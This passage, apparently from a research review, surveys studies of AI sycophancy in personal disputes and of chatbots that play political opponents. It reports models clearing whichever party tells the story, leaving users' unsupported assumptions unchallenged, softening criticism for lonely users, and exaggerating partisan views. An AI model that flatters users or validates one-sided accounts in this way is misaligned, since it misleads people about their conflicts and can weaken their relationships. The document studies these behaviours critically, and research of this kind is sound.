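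The human rate of 0% that the paper compares with the 51% results from how the team chose the posts. They kept only posts where Reddit readers had blamed the post's author. Any disagreement with those readers, whatever the reason, therefore counts as excess affirmation, and the comparison can't show a model siding with authors too rarely.

A new group of people would score above zero. Isley's participants scored 27%, and the posts they judged were probably clearer than average, because the team used only posts on which a second opinion had also gone against the author or on which the top comment was long enough to study. Measured against 27%, the models' excess would be about 24 points instead of 51. That gap is still large, though the comparison is rough because the sets of posts differ.

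The paper's headline claim, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, has the same weakness. The figure appears to average three percentage-point differences: 51 on the Reddit posts, 47 on statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, and 48 on general advice questions. Only the advice questions had a human rate above zero, at 39%.

A test that uses only the blamed party's account also can't separate sycophancy from standards that are milder than Reddit's for everyone.

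### Asking from both sides

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on who tells the story. They had GPT-4o retell 1,591 posts, in which readers had judged the writer not at fault, from the other person's point of view. Each model then read both versions in separate conversations and had to answer only "at fault" or "not at fault" about the person telling the story.

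Suppose two models each judge 100 disputes in which readers have picked out one wronged party and one wrongdoer.

| Verdicts when each party asks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the wronged party, blames the wrongdoer | 50 | 50 |
| Blames the wronged party, clears the wrongdoer | 50 | 0 |
| Clears both | 0 | 50 |
| Blames both | 0 | 0 |

Given only the wrongdoers' accounts, both models clear the wrongdoer in 50 of 100 disputes, so a researcher would also need the wronged parties' accounts to tell the models apart. Model A disagrees with Reddit's verdict in half the disputes, but its verdict is the same whichever party gives the account. In 50 disputes, Model B clears whichever party gives the account, so its leniency towards wrongdoers can't reflect a consistent judgment about who was right.

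The 11 real models cleared both parties in 48% of disputes on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40%, and three of the open models, from Meta and Mistral, in 67 or 68%.

This is much better evidence of flattery than the 51%, though not all of it is due to flattery. A model that answered "not at fault" 70% of the time, regardless of the story, would clear both parties in 49% of disputes. The forced choice also leaves out "neither is at fault", which is a reasonable verdict in some disputes.

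The narrators of the two versions don't always ask about the same act, either. In one pair, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. In the retelling, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out for a "much-needed" night with coworkers. A sensible person could answer no to both. The word "much-needed" also gives the mother an excuse that the teenager's account doesn't, so the test partly measures the effect of a one-sided account.

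### Accepting the user's version

A reply that gives no verdict can still reinforce a misunderstanding by treating the user's theory as fact. Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested this with 3,777 statements from an advice forum that contained an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. When models answered the paired disputes freely, they accepted both parties' framing in 76% of them. Ruth's belief that Daniel thinks her help is worth nothing is also an unsupported assumption.

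GPT-4o graded these replies, and it may find fault too often. In the original validation, Cheng, Yu and colleagues reported at least 83% agreement between GPT-4o and human majorities. But Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, had two people check GPT-4o's grades on newer replies, using the same instructions. Where the two people agreed, they judged that 30% of replies accepted the user's framing uncritically, while GPT-4o judged that 52% did. The 86% could therefore be well above what human graders would find, though even a rate of 30% would mean that many replies left users' theories about other people's motives unexamined.

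Preference ratings don't seem to explain why models accept the user's framing. In preference data on advice questions, the preferred answers validated the user's feelings a little more often than the rejected ones (38% against 33%), but both accepted the user's framing about equally often. The habit was also hard to train away. After DPO training to make Llama 3 8B less sycophantic, the share of paired disputes in which it validated both parties fell from 64% to 18%, but the share in which it accepted both parties' framing fell only from 80% to 55%.

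### The same quarrel in different words

Retelling a quarrel without changing the facts shouldn't change who is to blame. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests whether it changes models' verdicts. The researchers had a model rewrite 2,939 posts in 11 ways, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 for one of the forum's five verdicts.

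Rewriting a post in the third person changed 27.3% of the models' verdicts. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in a post, changed 7.5%, about the same as asking the same question again.

Retelling the story in the first person, but without the forum's jargon, changed 21.3% of verdicts, so much of the 27.3% may come from the story no longer sounding like Reddit rather than from whether the user is the person being judged. Many of the changes were also small, such as a move from "the other person is at fault" to "neither is". Across all 11 kinds of rewriting, 58% of changes switched whether the narrator got any blame. If that share holds for the third-person versions, about 16% of their verdicts switched in this way. Verdicts on the third-person versions moved away from blaming one person and towards blaming both or neither, rather than simply turning against the narrator.

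The models blamed narrators slightly more when the narrators defended themselves. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, such sentences raised blame of the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, whereas deference to users' opinions of themselves would have lowered it.

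Removing the request for a verdict changed the results most. On a sample balanced across the types of verdict, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when the prompt asked for a label and then an explanation, but in only 9.2% when the researchers sent just the story. About a fifth of the replies to unaltered posts sent this way gave no verdict. Another model sorted the free replies into the five categories. This sorting is rough, since two people doing the same task agreed on only 66% of replies, but they agreed on 89% when they only had to say whether the narrator got any blame.

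Forcing a model to choose a label may exaggerate how partisan it is in politics. In family quarrels, it probably makes the model look sterner than it is, because most people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot don't ask it to pick a label.

### A lean towards women

A model's verdict can change depending on who the people are. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write four versions of each of 11,270 conflicts between two people, one for each combination of genders. Four models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 70B, then judged whether the poster was at fault.

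Switching one person's gender changed 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of those changes must be random, because the models didn't always give the same verdict on identical text. Random changes should favour men and women equally, but 64 to 73% of the changes favoured women. Changes favouring women outnumbered those favouring men by 1.7 to 5.2 per 100 comparisons.

The other party's gender affected the models' verdicts more than the poster's did. The odds of the poster being blamed were 9 to 52% lower when the poster was a woman, but 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other party was a woman. In one example, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because the degree doesn't seem worth the rent and debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

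A ninefold rise in the odds can produce a net shift of only a few verdicts in a hundred, because most posts are so far from borderline that even a large change in the odds leaves their verdicts the same.

Swapping genders in a romantic relationship also changes whether the couple is gay or straight, which could itself affect the verdict. When the researchers excluded romantic and unclear relationships, the odds of blame were still about 2 to 4 times as high when the other party was a woman. So whether the couple is gay or straight may explain part of the effect, but not all of it.

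Unlike sycophancy, this bias doesn't depend on who is asking, so it would help Ruth whichever sibling consulted the model. It probably wouldn't help her much, because the effect was weaker in family conflicts. An auditor who checked only whether models insult women would miss this bias.

### When the user is lonely

Users also mention how they feel, and some assistants save this information. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether such information softens criticism. They first asked seven models to comment on the narrator's actions in 200 Reddit posts, treating the narrator as someone other than the user. They then sent each post again as the user's own message, with no instruction.

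In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was a jerk in college, says nothing and pushes the jury to convict. The model calls this conduct highly unethical when asked to evaluate the narrator. When the user is the juror, it suggests that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. With an added note that the user has been feeling sad, its reply includes "It's natural to have feelings about the outcome".

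When the models answered the user directly, they dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical judgments. But the prompt for these answers also left out the request for an evaluation, and in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test that omission was enough to remove most of the blame. The experiment therefore can't separate tact towards the user from the effect of not being asked to judge.

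The effect of emotion is easier to isolate, because the prompts differed only in the note about the user's feelings. Saying that the user had been lonely raised the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and distress raised it by 10.3. Joy also raised it by 7.8 points, so more than half of the loneliness effect might come from mentioning any feeling. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate changed most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Claude's rate changed little when a background note described the user's feelings, but it changed by 16 points when users themselves said they were distressed.

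Some softening is probably kind, since a lonely person who has behaved badly may take criticism better after some sympathy. But these replies left the criticism out, and a lonely user may have fewer friends to offer it.

### Warm words and changed verdicts

Isley and colleagues argue that many measures of sycophancy confuse it with conversational receptiveness, psychologists' term for language that shows a willingness to engage with someone's view while disagreeing with it. A receptive speaker acknowledges the other person's perspective, looks for common ground and hedges. The graders in *ELEPHANT* count some of these features as signs of sycophancy.

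To test the overlap, Isley and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite Reddit comments more receptively without changing the verdicts. A check found the same verdict in 97.9% of the rewrites. The rewrites still scored much higher on sycophancy than the originals, mainly because the graders marked almost all of them as validating and positive.

On a seven-point scale, the 200 participants rated the receptive rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals, and 1.66 points higher when they thought the poster was in the wrong. They also expected the poster to be more likely to listen. The gain was only 0.13 points for comments written by models, which were already fairly warm. The participants were guessing about someone else's reaction, so the results don't show that a receptive reply changes anyone's mind.

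The team then measured whether verdicts, as opposed to tone, depend on who is asking. They gave each model two versions of a post, one in the user's own words and one about a "Person A", and compared the replies. A pair scored 1 if the reply to the user was softer on the poster, 0 if it was harsher, and 0.5 if the verdicts matched. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all averaged between 0.47 and 0.50. The older Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56, which means softer replies outnumbered harsher ones by 12 in every 100 pairs.

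This is good evidence that the three newer models don't simply favour the user. It doesn't show that they are consistent, because 20 softer replies and 20 harsher ones would also average 0.5. The scoring is also coarse. In one pair, the model flatly told the user that calling a friend's opinion stupid was wrong, but called it "slightly" wrong when the same conflict was described in the third person. The grader counted these as the same verdict.

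A model's warmth and its verdict aren't fully independent in practice. When Isley and colleagues instructed models to be more receptive, Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. The scores rose only to 0.48 and 0.50 when the models answered first and then rewrote their answers more warmly. A developer who wants a kinder assistant should probably have the model settle its judgment before adjusting its tone.

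### Do the older findings hold for newer models?

Klem and Peters repeated the two-sided test in spring 2026 on 1,000 of the paired disputes. They tested each model through its API, as nearly all earlier researchers had, and also in the consumer app. The table gives the share of disputes in which the model cleared both parties.

| Company | Model in *ELEPHANT* | 2026 model, API | 2026 model, app |
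|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Flash: 11% | 21% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 15% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 22% | 38% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 22% | ChatGPT-5.3: 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 65% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 82% | 43% |

A year of new models brought no general improvement. The 48% average no longer describes the American companies' models when they are used through the API, though it never described those companies' best models very well. In the apps, where most people ask for advice, ChatGPT comes close to that average.

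Klem and Peters can't tell which feature of the apps makes the difference. Different hidden instructions seem the likelier cause of DeepSeek's reversal. Klem and Peters suggest it may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but culture can't easily explain a gap between an API and an app that the same company built. In a possible exception to the general picture, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short course project, reports less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

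Models also still seem to side with about half of the posters whom Reddit blamed. In Isley's data, GPT-5.6 Terra blamed the poster in about 50% of 1,892 such posts, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 46%. The rest include mixed verdicts as well as outright support, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier 51%. The models were no harsher when the same story was about a stranger, so most of their disagreement with Reddit is probably leniency towards whoever's side of the story they read, rather than flattery of the user.

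That also explains how a model could do well on Isley's test and badly on the two-sided one. The "Person A" version keeps the poster's choice of which facts to include and which to leave out, while the two-sided test replaces the whole account with the other party's. A model can give the same verdict on Ruth's account whether or not Ruth is the one asking, and still clear Daniel when it reads his account.

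The results on wording, gender and emotion come mostly from older or smaller models and need repeating on current ones. New tests could also let models ask for more information instead of forcing a verdict, as some Reddit readers do when a story seems suspiciously tidy. A model that may only answer "at fault" or "not at fault" can't ask Ruth whether her brother knows about the hours.

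## Experiments on people discussing their own conflicts

An audit shows what a model writes to Ruth, but not whether a flattering reply influences her. Cheng and colleagues counted how often models affirm users, and also ran three experiments, with 2,405 Americans in total, to test how such replies affect the people who read them. They randomly assigned each person an AI reply that either took their side or blamed them.

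### In the place of someone Reddit had blamed

Experiments 2a and 2b used four quarrels in which the poster had been blamed by Reddit readers but cleared by GPT-4o. In one, someone whose wife is six weeks pregnant shares the news at a family Christmas in the home of a brother whose wife miscarried three weeks earlier. In another, a 15-year-old says in front of her mother's relatives that it was her aunt who really raised her.

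Participants imagined being the poster. Some read GPT-4o's defence of the poster, while others read a critical reply in which GPT-4o restated the Reddit commenter's arguments in its usual style. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better, or changing something about themselves.

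In 2a, which had 804 participants, people who read the defence rated themselves about two points more right than people who read the criticism, and about a point and a half less willing to repair. In their messages, three quarters of the people who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read a defence. A message is closer to behaviour than a rating, but nobody received these messages. Participants were also told to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which pushed them to take a position.

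Experiment 2a also varied the tone. Some replies were plain, while others made the same points in the voice of a close friend, opening with "Hey there". Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The effect of flattery on feeling right differed between warm and plain replies by only 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.38. Even a difference of 0.51 points would be small beside the two-point difference between people whose replies defended them and people whose replies criticised them. Making a flattering assistant sound less friendly would therefore probably not reduce its effect on people's judgment.

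In experiment 2b, the researchers told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and told the others that an AI had, though AI had written all the replies. Participants trusted the supposedly human replies more and rated them higher in quality. The label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so labeling a reply "written by AI" may do little to protect a reader from flattery.

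Flattery had a stronger effect on participants in 2b who saw the adviser as more objective. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of labels, because people judged the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply. They may have called it objective because it had already persuaded them.

### Eight rounds about a real conflict

In Study 3, each of 800 people had an eight-round live chat with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own past. To qualify, they had to remember something "very similar" to one of four situations, such as leaving a sibling off a guest list or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. About half of the 1,713 people recruited couldn't do so and left the study.

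The table gives the average rating in the flattering group minus the average in the other group, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, imagined conflict | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| 2b, imagined conflict | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| 3, own conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

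The percentages depend on where the scale starts. If it had run from 0 to 6, the same answers would have turned the 25% into about 33%. The average scores are easier to interpret. In Study 3, participants' sense of being right averaged about 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after the other chats, while their willingness to make amends averaged about 4.4 after flattery and 4.9 after the other chats. Even the flattered participants were, on average, slightly willing to make amends.

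The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones. A plausible reason is that people know far more about their own conflict than about one they read about in a paragraph, and may have made up their minds long ago. But the two kinds of experiment also differed in length and in how the AI behaved, so the comparison can't show that this is the reason.

### Flattery compared with disapproval

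The other model in Study 3 was biased against the user. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues includes the instructions, which told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were told to stay polite and empathetic. Because the instructions fixed the verdict in advance, a participant who had behaved perfectly well could spend eight rounds with an AI that blamed them.

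People who received flattery were half a point less willing to repair the conflict than people who received disapproval. Flattery may have reduced willingness, disapproval may have increased it, or both may have happened. The study had no group that spent the same time without an AI, which would have helped to separate these effects.

The experiment also had no neutral version, because people in the team's tests often took neutral replies as approval. Even so, the comparison gives developers some reason for optimism, because changing an assistant's stance can make people readier to apologise, after only eight rounds and without a cold tone. The team had told both models not to suggest actions unless the user asked about one, so the disapproving model wasn't simply urging everyone to say sorry.

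Being more willing to apologise isn't always better, though. The researchers chose the four situations because reasonable people could side with either party, which left room for participants to change their minds. Nobody knows which of the 800 were in the wrong. Some of the people who became humbler after talking to the disapproving model may have owed no apology, and some of those who were flattered may have been right to feel sure. The experiment shows that an AI can change how people judge themselves, but not whether it makes that judgment more accurate.

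The study also measured participants' intentions right after a single session, not their later behavior. That behavior would have been poor evidence of the chat's effect anyway, because the researchers told every participant at the end that the AI's stance had been assigned. The other people in the conflicts, such as uninvited siblings and annoyed partners, never gave their versions, so the researchers couldn't check whether participants had come to understand them better or worse.

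### Where the other person went

The chats suggest that flattery might preserve a misunderstanding by leaving out the other person's perspective. The flattering model mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did, and fewer than 10% of its replies brought up how that person might have seen things.

This may be why flattered people were less willing to repair the relationship, but the experiment can't establish that, because a model instructed to argue that the user was wrong will naturally talk about the person they wronged. To test the explanation, researchers could give both groups the same verdict and vary only whether the reply discusses the other person's side.

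Participants didn't seem to notice that they were hearing a one-sided case. In their written reflections, 7% of the flattered group and 8% of the other group described the AI as objective or unbiased. Participants rated the flattering model higher in quality and were more willing to use it again, and developers use such preferences in training.

### The exchange in *Science*

The journal that published the experiments later printed a letter about them, with a reply. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments establish a causal link but questioned the human baseline behind the claim that AI affirms people more than humans do. The baseline used popular online comments and expert answers, which may not resemble ordinary conversation, where people also flatter each other. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic assistant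 might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, according to extracts in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), a blog post about the exchange.

Cheng and colleagues concede in their reply that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor, a neutral outsider and more. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect neutrality from AI, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They say it is an open question whether close friends would differ more or less from AI.

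Meng's point about the baseline matters little for the three experiments themselves, since they compared participants with one another, but it does affect what to conclude from them. If Ruth would otherwise have phoned a friend who always takes her side, a flattering assistant might leave her no worse off. The experiments didn't test this, because none of them had anyone talk to a friend.

Experiment 2a suggests that people will put up with hearing they are wrong if the adviser is friendly about it. When replies were plain, people were 0.83 points more willing to return to the flattering adviser than to the critical one. When replies were warm, that gap was only about 0.26 points, based on the preprint's figures, and the gap in moral trust, which was 0.61 points for plain replies, disappeared. Only the change in moral trust remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the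 experiment needs repeating.

### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), who included Cheng, added the neutral comparison that the earlier experiments lacked in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Their five studies involved 3,075 Americans. All versions of the AI used GPT-4o. For the neutral version, GPT-4o drafted a reply with no instructions about taking sides, and a second pass removed any affirming language. A challenging version pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

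In the longest study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to the flattering, neutral or challenging version, or to a group without AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, because flattery could do the most harm there.

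Participants in the neutral group preferred close friends and family to their AI as a source of advice. In the flattering group, this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. The flattered participants were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction was a fifth of a standard deviation, which most people would call small.

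It is also unclear which group changed, because the satisfaction result compares the flattering version with the neutral one, and the group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys. Flattery may have lowered people's satisfaction, or neutral conversations may have raised it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people came to judge their friends by the standard of a chatbot that always understood them. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the flattering group was 0.13. This gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so something else could have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

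Several feared effects didn't appear. Compared with the neutral version, the flattering version had no significant effect on people's intellectual humility or on how well they felt understood by others. Nor did it lead them to rate themselves more favourably than the average person.

A separate experiment on 592 people measured the effects of a single conversation right after it ended. Before the chat, each participant named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice. Those who got the flattering version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by that person (0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26). Ruth might therefore be less inclined to call the cousin who could tell her that Daniel doesn't know about her hours.

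### Does flattery make people blame the other side?

Ibrahim's team suspected that a flattering chat might worsen people's opinion of whoever they had quarrelled with, and tested this in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. One flattering conversation about a conflict did not increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with a neutral one.

This result does not necessarily contradict Study 3, because Study 3 compared flattery with disapproval and this one compared it with neutrality. The three-week study shows the same pattern for certainty. Flattered participants felt surer of their views than those with the challenging AI, but not significantly surer than those with the neutral one. If neutral replies leave people about as sure of themselves as flattering ones do, much of the effect in Study 3 may have come from the disapproval.

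The evidence for this isn't conclusive. Blaming the other person isn't the same as feeling right oneself, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect. In another of the five studies, people said the flattering AI gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next than the neutral one did. Still, removing flattery may not be enough to correct a misunderstanding. If a neutral assistant politely summarised Ruth's account without mentioning that Daniel may not know about her hours, her belief would probably stay the same.

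People may not choose the assistant that does mention it. When 500 participants tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected if all were equally popular. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Holding back an angry message

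In all these experiments, the AI heard from one person, but some researchers are building tools for both people in a quarrel. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat app for couples who argue by text. When someone tries to send an insult, accusation or command, a language model holds the message back and shows the sender a warning that the partner doesn't see. The sender can then rewrite the message or send it anyway.

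The fuller versions also suggest a rewording based on Nonviolent Communication, psychologist Marshall Rosenberg's method, in which people describe what happened without judging it, say what they feel and need, and make a specific request. A button gives a private analysis of what both partners may be feeling, based on their last 20 messages. Because the model reads both partners' words, it is more likely than Ruth's assistant to detect that they disagree about a fact, but it has no information about the dispute beyond what they have typed.

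The researchers tested three versions on 31 people from 18 couples. One only gave a warning, another added guidance in a neutral tone, and a third gave guidance in a friendly tone, with points and thumbs-up emojis for rewriting a message. Each couple had four 16-minute text discussions of real disagreements, one of them without any help. The researchers left out the most upsetting topics.

Afterwards, participants rated their own self-reflection and empathy on a seven-point scale. The median was 5.17 without help, 5.83 with the neutral guide and 6.00 with the friendly one. Only the friendly guide was significantly better than no help, and Chan and colleagues conclude that changing how people think requires an empathetic tone. The data don't fully support this, because the two guides did not differ significantly. The friendly guide also added the points and emojis, so tone wasn't the only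 difference between them.

The ratings have other weaknesses. Participants knew which version they were using and could probably guess that it was meant to help. The analysis treated partners as independent cases, even though they had just had the same argument. The improvement in behaviour, from a median of 5.00 without help to 5.71 with either guide, comes from questionnaires, not a count of hostile messages.

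In the four-week field phase that followed, couples could open the app whenever a real conflict began. Seven couples completed the phase by using all three versions. Couples could leave the app out of any argument they considered too private, so the arguments in the study were probably not their worst. The team interviewed the participants but ran no statistics because there were so few of them. Several said they ignored the friendly guide's longer messages in a heated argument and found the shorter neutral ones easier to take in. A tool that works in a scheduled discussion may therefore fail in the heated arguments it was built for.

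### Two readings of the same argument

*ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) deals with arguments that were already over. In its survey of young adults in relationships, 56% of those who had used AI after a conflict said they had used it to work out what their partner was thinking or doing. One woman interviewed for the study described the result as "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other". Her partner's chatbot had been given only his side and kept making the conflict worse.

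ASIDE replays a couple's text argument as a scene with two cartoon figures. A language model reads the chat log and a short statement from each partner, picks 5 to 12 important moments, and writes a thought bubble for each person at each moment. Each partner corrects the guesses about their own feelings, then edits the guesses about the other's. Neither sees the other's edits until both have finished. They then watch the scene together and compare the two readings on cards. In an example from Zhang's team, Amber had felt vulnerable, but Blake thought she was trying to hurt him.

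Ten couples each used it once, for about an hour. One participant had taken "let's cool down for a bit" as the start of a long silence, when her partner had meant a short pause. This was the same kind of misperception as Ruth's, and the partner corrected it himself; the model only had to give him an occasion to do so.

Participants changed or rejected 35% of the model's guesses about their own feelings and 31% of its guesses about their partner, which they had no direct way to check. Someone who asks a chatbot what their partner was thinking gets a similar guess, with nobody there to correct it.

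After the session, participants' confidence that they understood their partner had clearly risen, from a median of 4.17 to 5.33 on a seven-point scale. Their self-rated perspective-taking rose from 5.00 to 5.75, which was not quite statistically significant. The study had no comparison group, so an hour of structured attention to the argument might have had the same effect without the AI.

Greater confidence could even be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite 25 experiments by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in which imagining another person's perspective did not help people judge it more accurately, but asking the person did. ASIDE includes a form of asking, which is a good reason to expect better understanding. The system already collects each partner's reading of the other's feelings and what the other reported feeling, but Zhang and colleagues didn't score how closely the two matched. Researchers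 could ask each partner for a new reading after the session, about moments the replay left out, and check whether the matches improved more than in couples who just reread the chat together.

The method also needs two willing people, and the team excluded couples with a history of violence or severe distress. Ruth could use it only if Daniel agreed to join her and they had argued about the bill in writing.

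## Experiments on people discussing politics with AI

Researchers can check people's beliefs about a political party more easily than their beliefs about a brother or a partner, because they can survey the party's supporters. They can then test whether talking with an AI makes people's beliefs about the party more accurate.

### What partisans get wrong about each other

Some of the errors people make about the other party concern policy. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans six questions about environmentally friendly shopping, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. Republicans averaged 3.73 and Democrats 4.15, so both groups were in favour. But Democrats underestimated Republicans' answers by about one and a half standard deviations,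 and so thought the average Republican was opposed. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

Other errors are about motives, like Ruth's belief about her brother. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, use three measures from earlier American surveys:

- The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's supporters rate its morality, intelligence and other traits and how the other party rates them.
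- The subversion gap compares how willing people think the other party is to undermine democracy for its own benefit with how willing that party's supporters say it is.
- The meta-perception gap compares people's guesses about the other side's ratings of each party with the ratings the other side actually gave.

In the original surveys, people overestimated how willing the other party was to undermine democracy and how extreme its opinions of both parties were.

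These measures aren't equally good at detecting mistakes. The hostility gap has no correct value, because there is no objective measure of how moral Democrats are. The subversion gap relies on what supporters say about their own party, which may be too generous. The meta-perception gap has the clearest standard, because people are usually the best source on their own opinions.

### Ten minutes with the other party

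After making their guesses, the 500 participants talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to answer as a typical supporter of the other party. Participants had to find out how that party thinks about environmental policy. Afterwards, their guesses were more accurate by an average of 0.39 points on the five-point scale, and their warmth towards the other party had risen by 4.3 points out of 100. Democrats' guesses, which had been less accurate at the start, improved more.

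Everyone talked with the chatbot, so there was no control group. Some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Lira Luttges and colleagues later ran experiments with control groups, but those measured warmth and behaviour, so the evidence that the chatbot made people friendlier is better than the evidence that it made them more accurate.

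In one controlled experiment, 679 Democrats either talked with the "Republican" chatbot, debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, or played Space Invaders. Afterwards, the average warmth towards Republicans was 29 out of 100 among those who had talked with the "Republican" chatbot and 17 in each of the other two groups. In another experiment, 1,069 people from both parties chose between talking to a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and contemplating their own death for three minutes. Of those who had first chatted with a bot playing a supporter of the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

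In an experiment with 1,104 Democrats, the chatbot raised warmth ratings by 9.75 points immediately afterwards but by only about 1 point a week later, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the main analysis. In a rank-based analysis, which suits such skewed ratings better, about a fifth of the initial increase remained.

Lira Luttges and colleagues think the chatbots worked mainly by contradicting stereotypes. Another language model detected far more stereotype-breaking content in these conversations than in the ones about pets, but a conversation about cats and dogs is unlikely to cover what Republicans believe. Stronger evidence is that the people whose guesses improved most also warmed most, although paying closer attention could have caused both.

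### How accurate is the portrait?

A chatbot playing a political opponent can give users a wrong idea of what that opponent believes. When the researchers put the six environmental questions to their chatbots, the "Republican" averaged 3.08 and the "Democrat" 4.58, a gap of about 1.5 points. The gap between real supporters of the two parties was 0.42 points.

Let *b* be a person's guess, *t* the truth and *p* the chatbot's portrait. If the person moves a fraction *w* of the way from the guess to the portrait, then

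new error = (1 − *w*)(*b* − *t*) + *w*(*p* − *t*)

The same chatbot can correct one user and mislead another. Suppose a Democrat guesses that Republicans average 2.2, which is 1.53 too low. Moving halfway to the chatbot's 3.08 cuts the error to 1.09, and moving all the way cuts it to 0.65. A better-informed Democrat who guessed 3.6 would start only 0.13 too low, and moving halfway to 3.08 would triple that error.

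Republicans' guesses improved a little even though the "Democrat" chatbot was further from the truth than their average guess. An average guess can be close to the truth even when many individual guesses are far too high or too low, so the chatbot may have helped the people who were furthest off. It may also have described Democrats more accurately in conversation than in its questionnaire answers.

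Other studies suggest that exaggeration is common. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, to place the American parties on issues such as health insurance. They compared the answers with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves, using this formula:

model's placement of a party = (1 + γ) × that party's true average − γ × the other party's true average

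If γ is 0, the placement is accurate, and if it is above 0, the model exaggerates the difference. If Republicans averaged 5 and Democrats 3, a model with a γ of 0.5 would place Republicans at 6. In the environmental experiment, the figures give a γ of about 1.5 for the "Republican" chatbot and 1.0 for the "Democrat".

Human respondents also exaggerated the parties' positions, but the models often exaggerated more. Some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate, because "the Republican Party" can mean its politicians, who may hold stronger views than its voters. That doesn't explain why the models went further than people who answered the same question. Describing this kind of stereotyping in the prompt reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

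Models may exaggerate one political side more than the other. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, a 2025 study, used six models from three families to simulate over 1,000 social media users. The simulated users were more hostile and used more partisan hashtags and emojis than the real users they imitated, and the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

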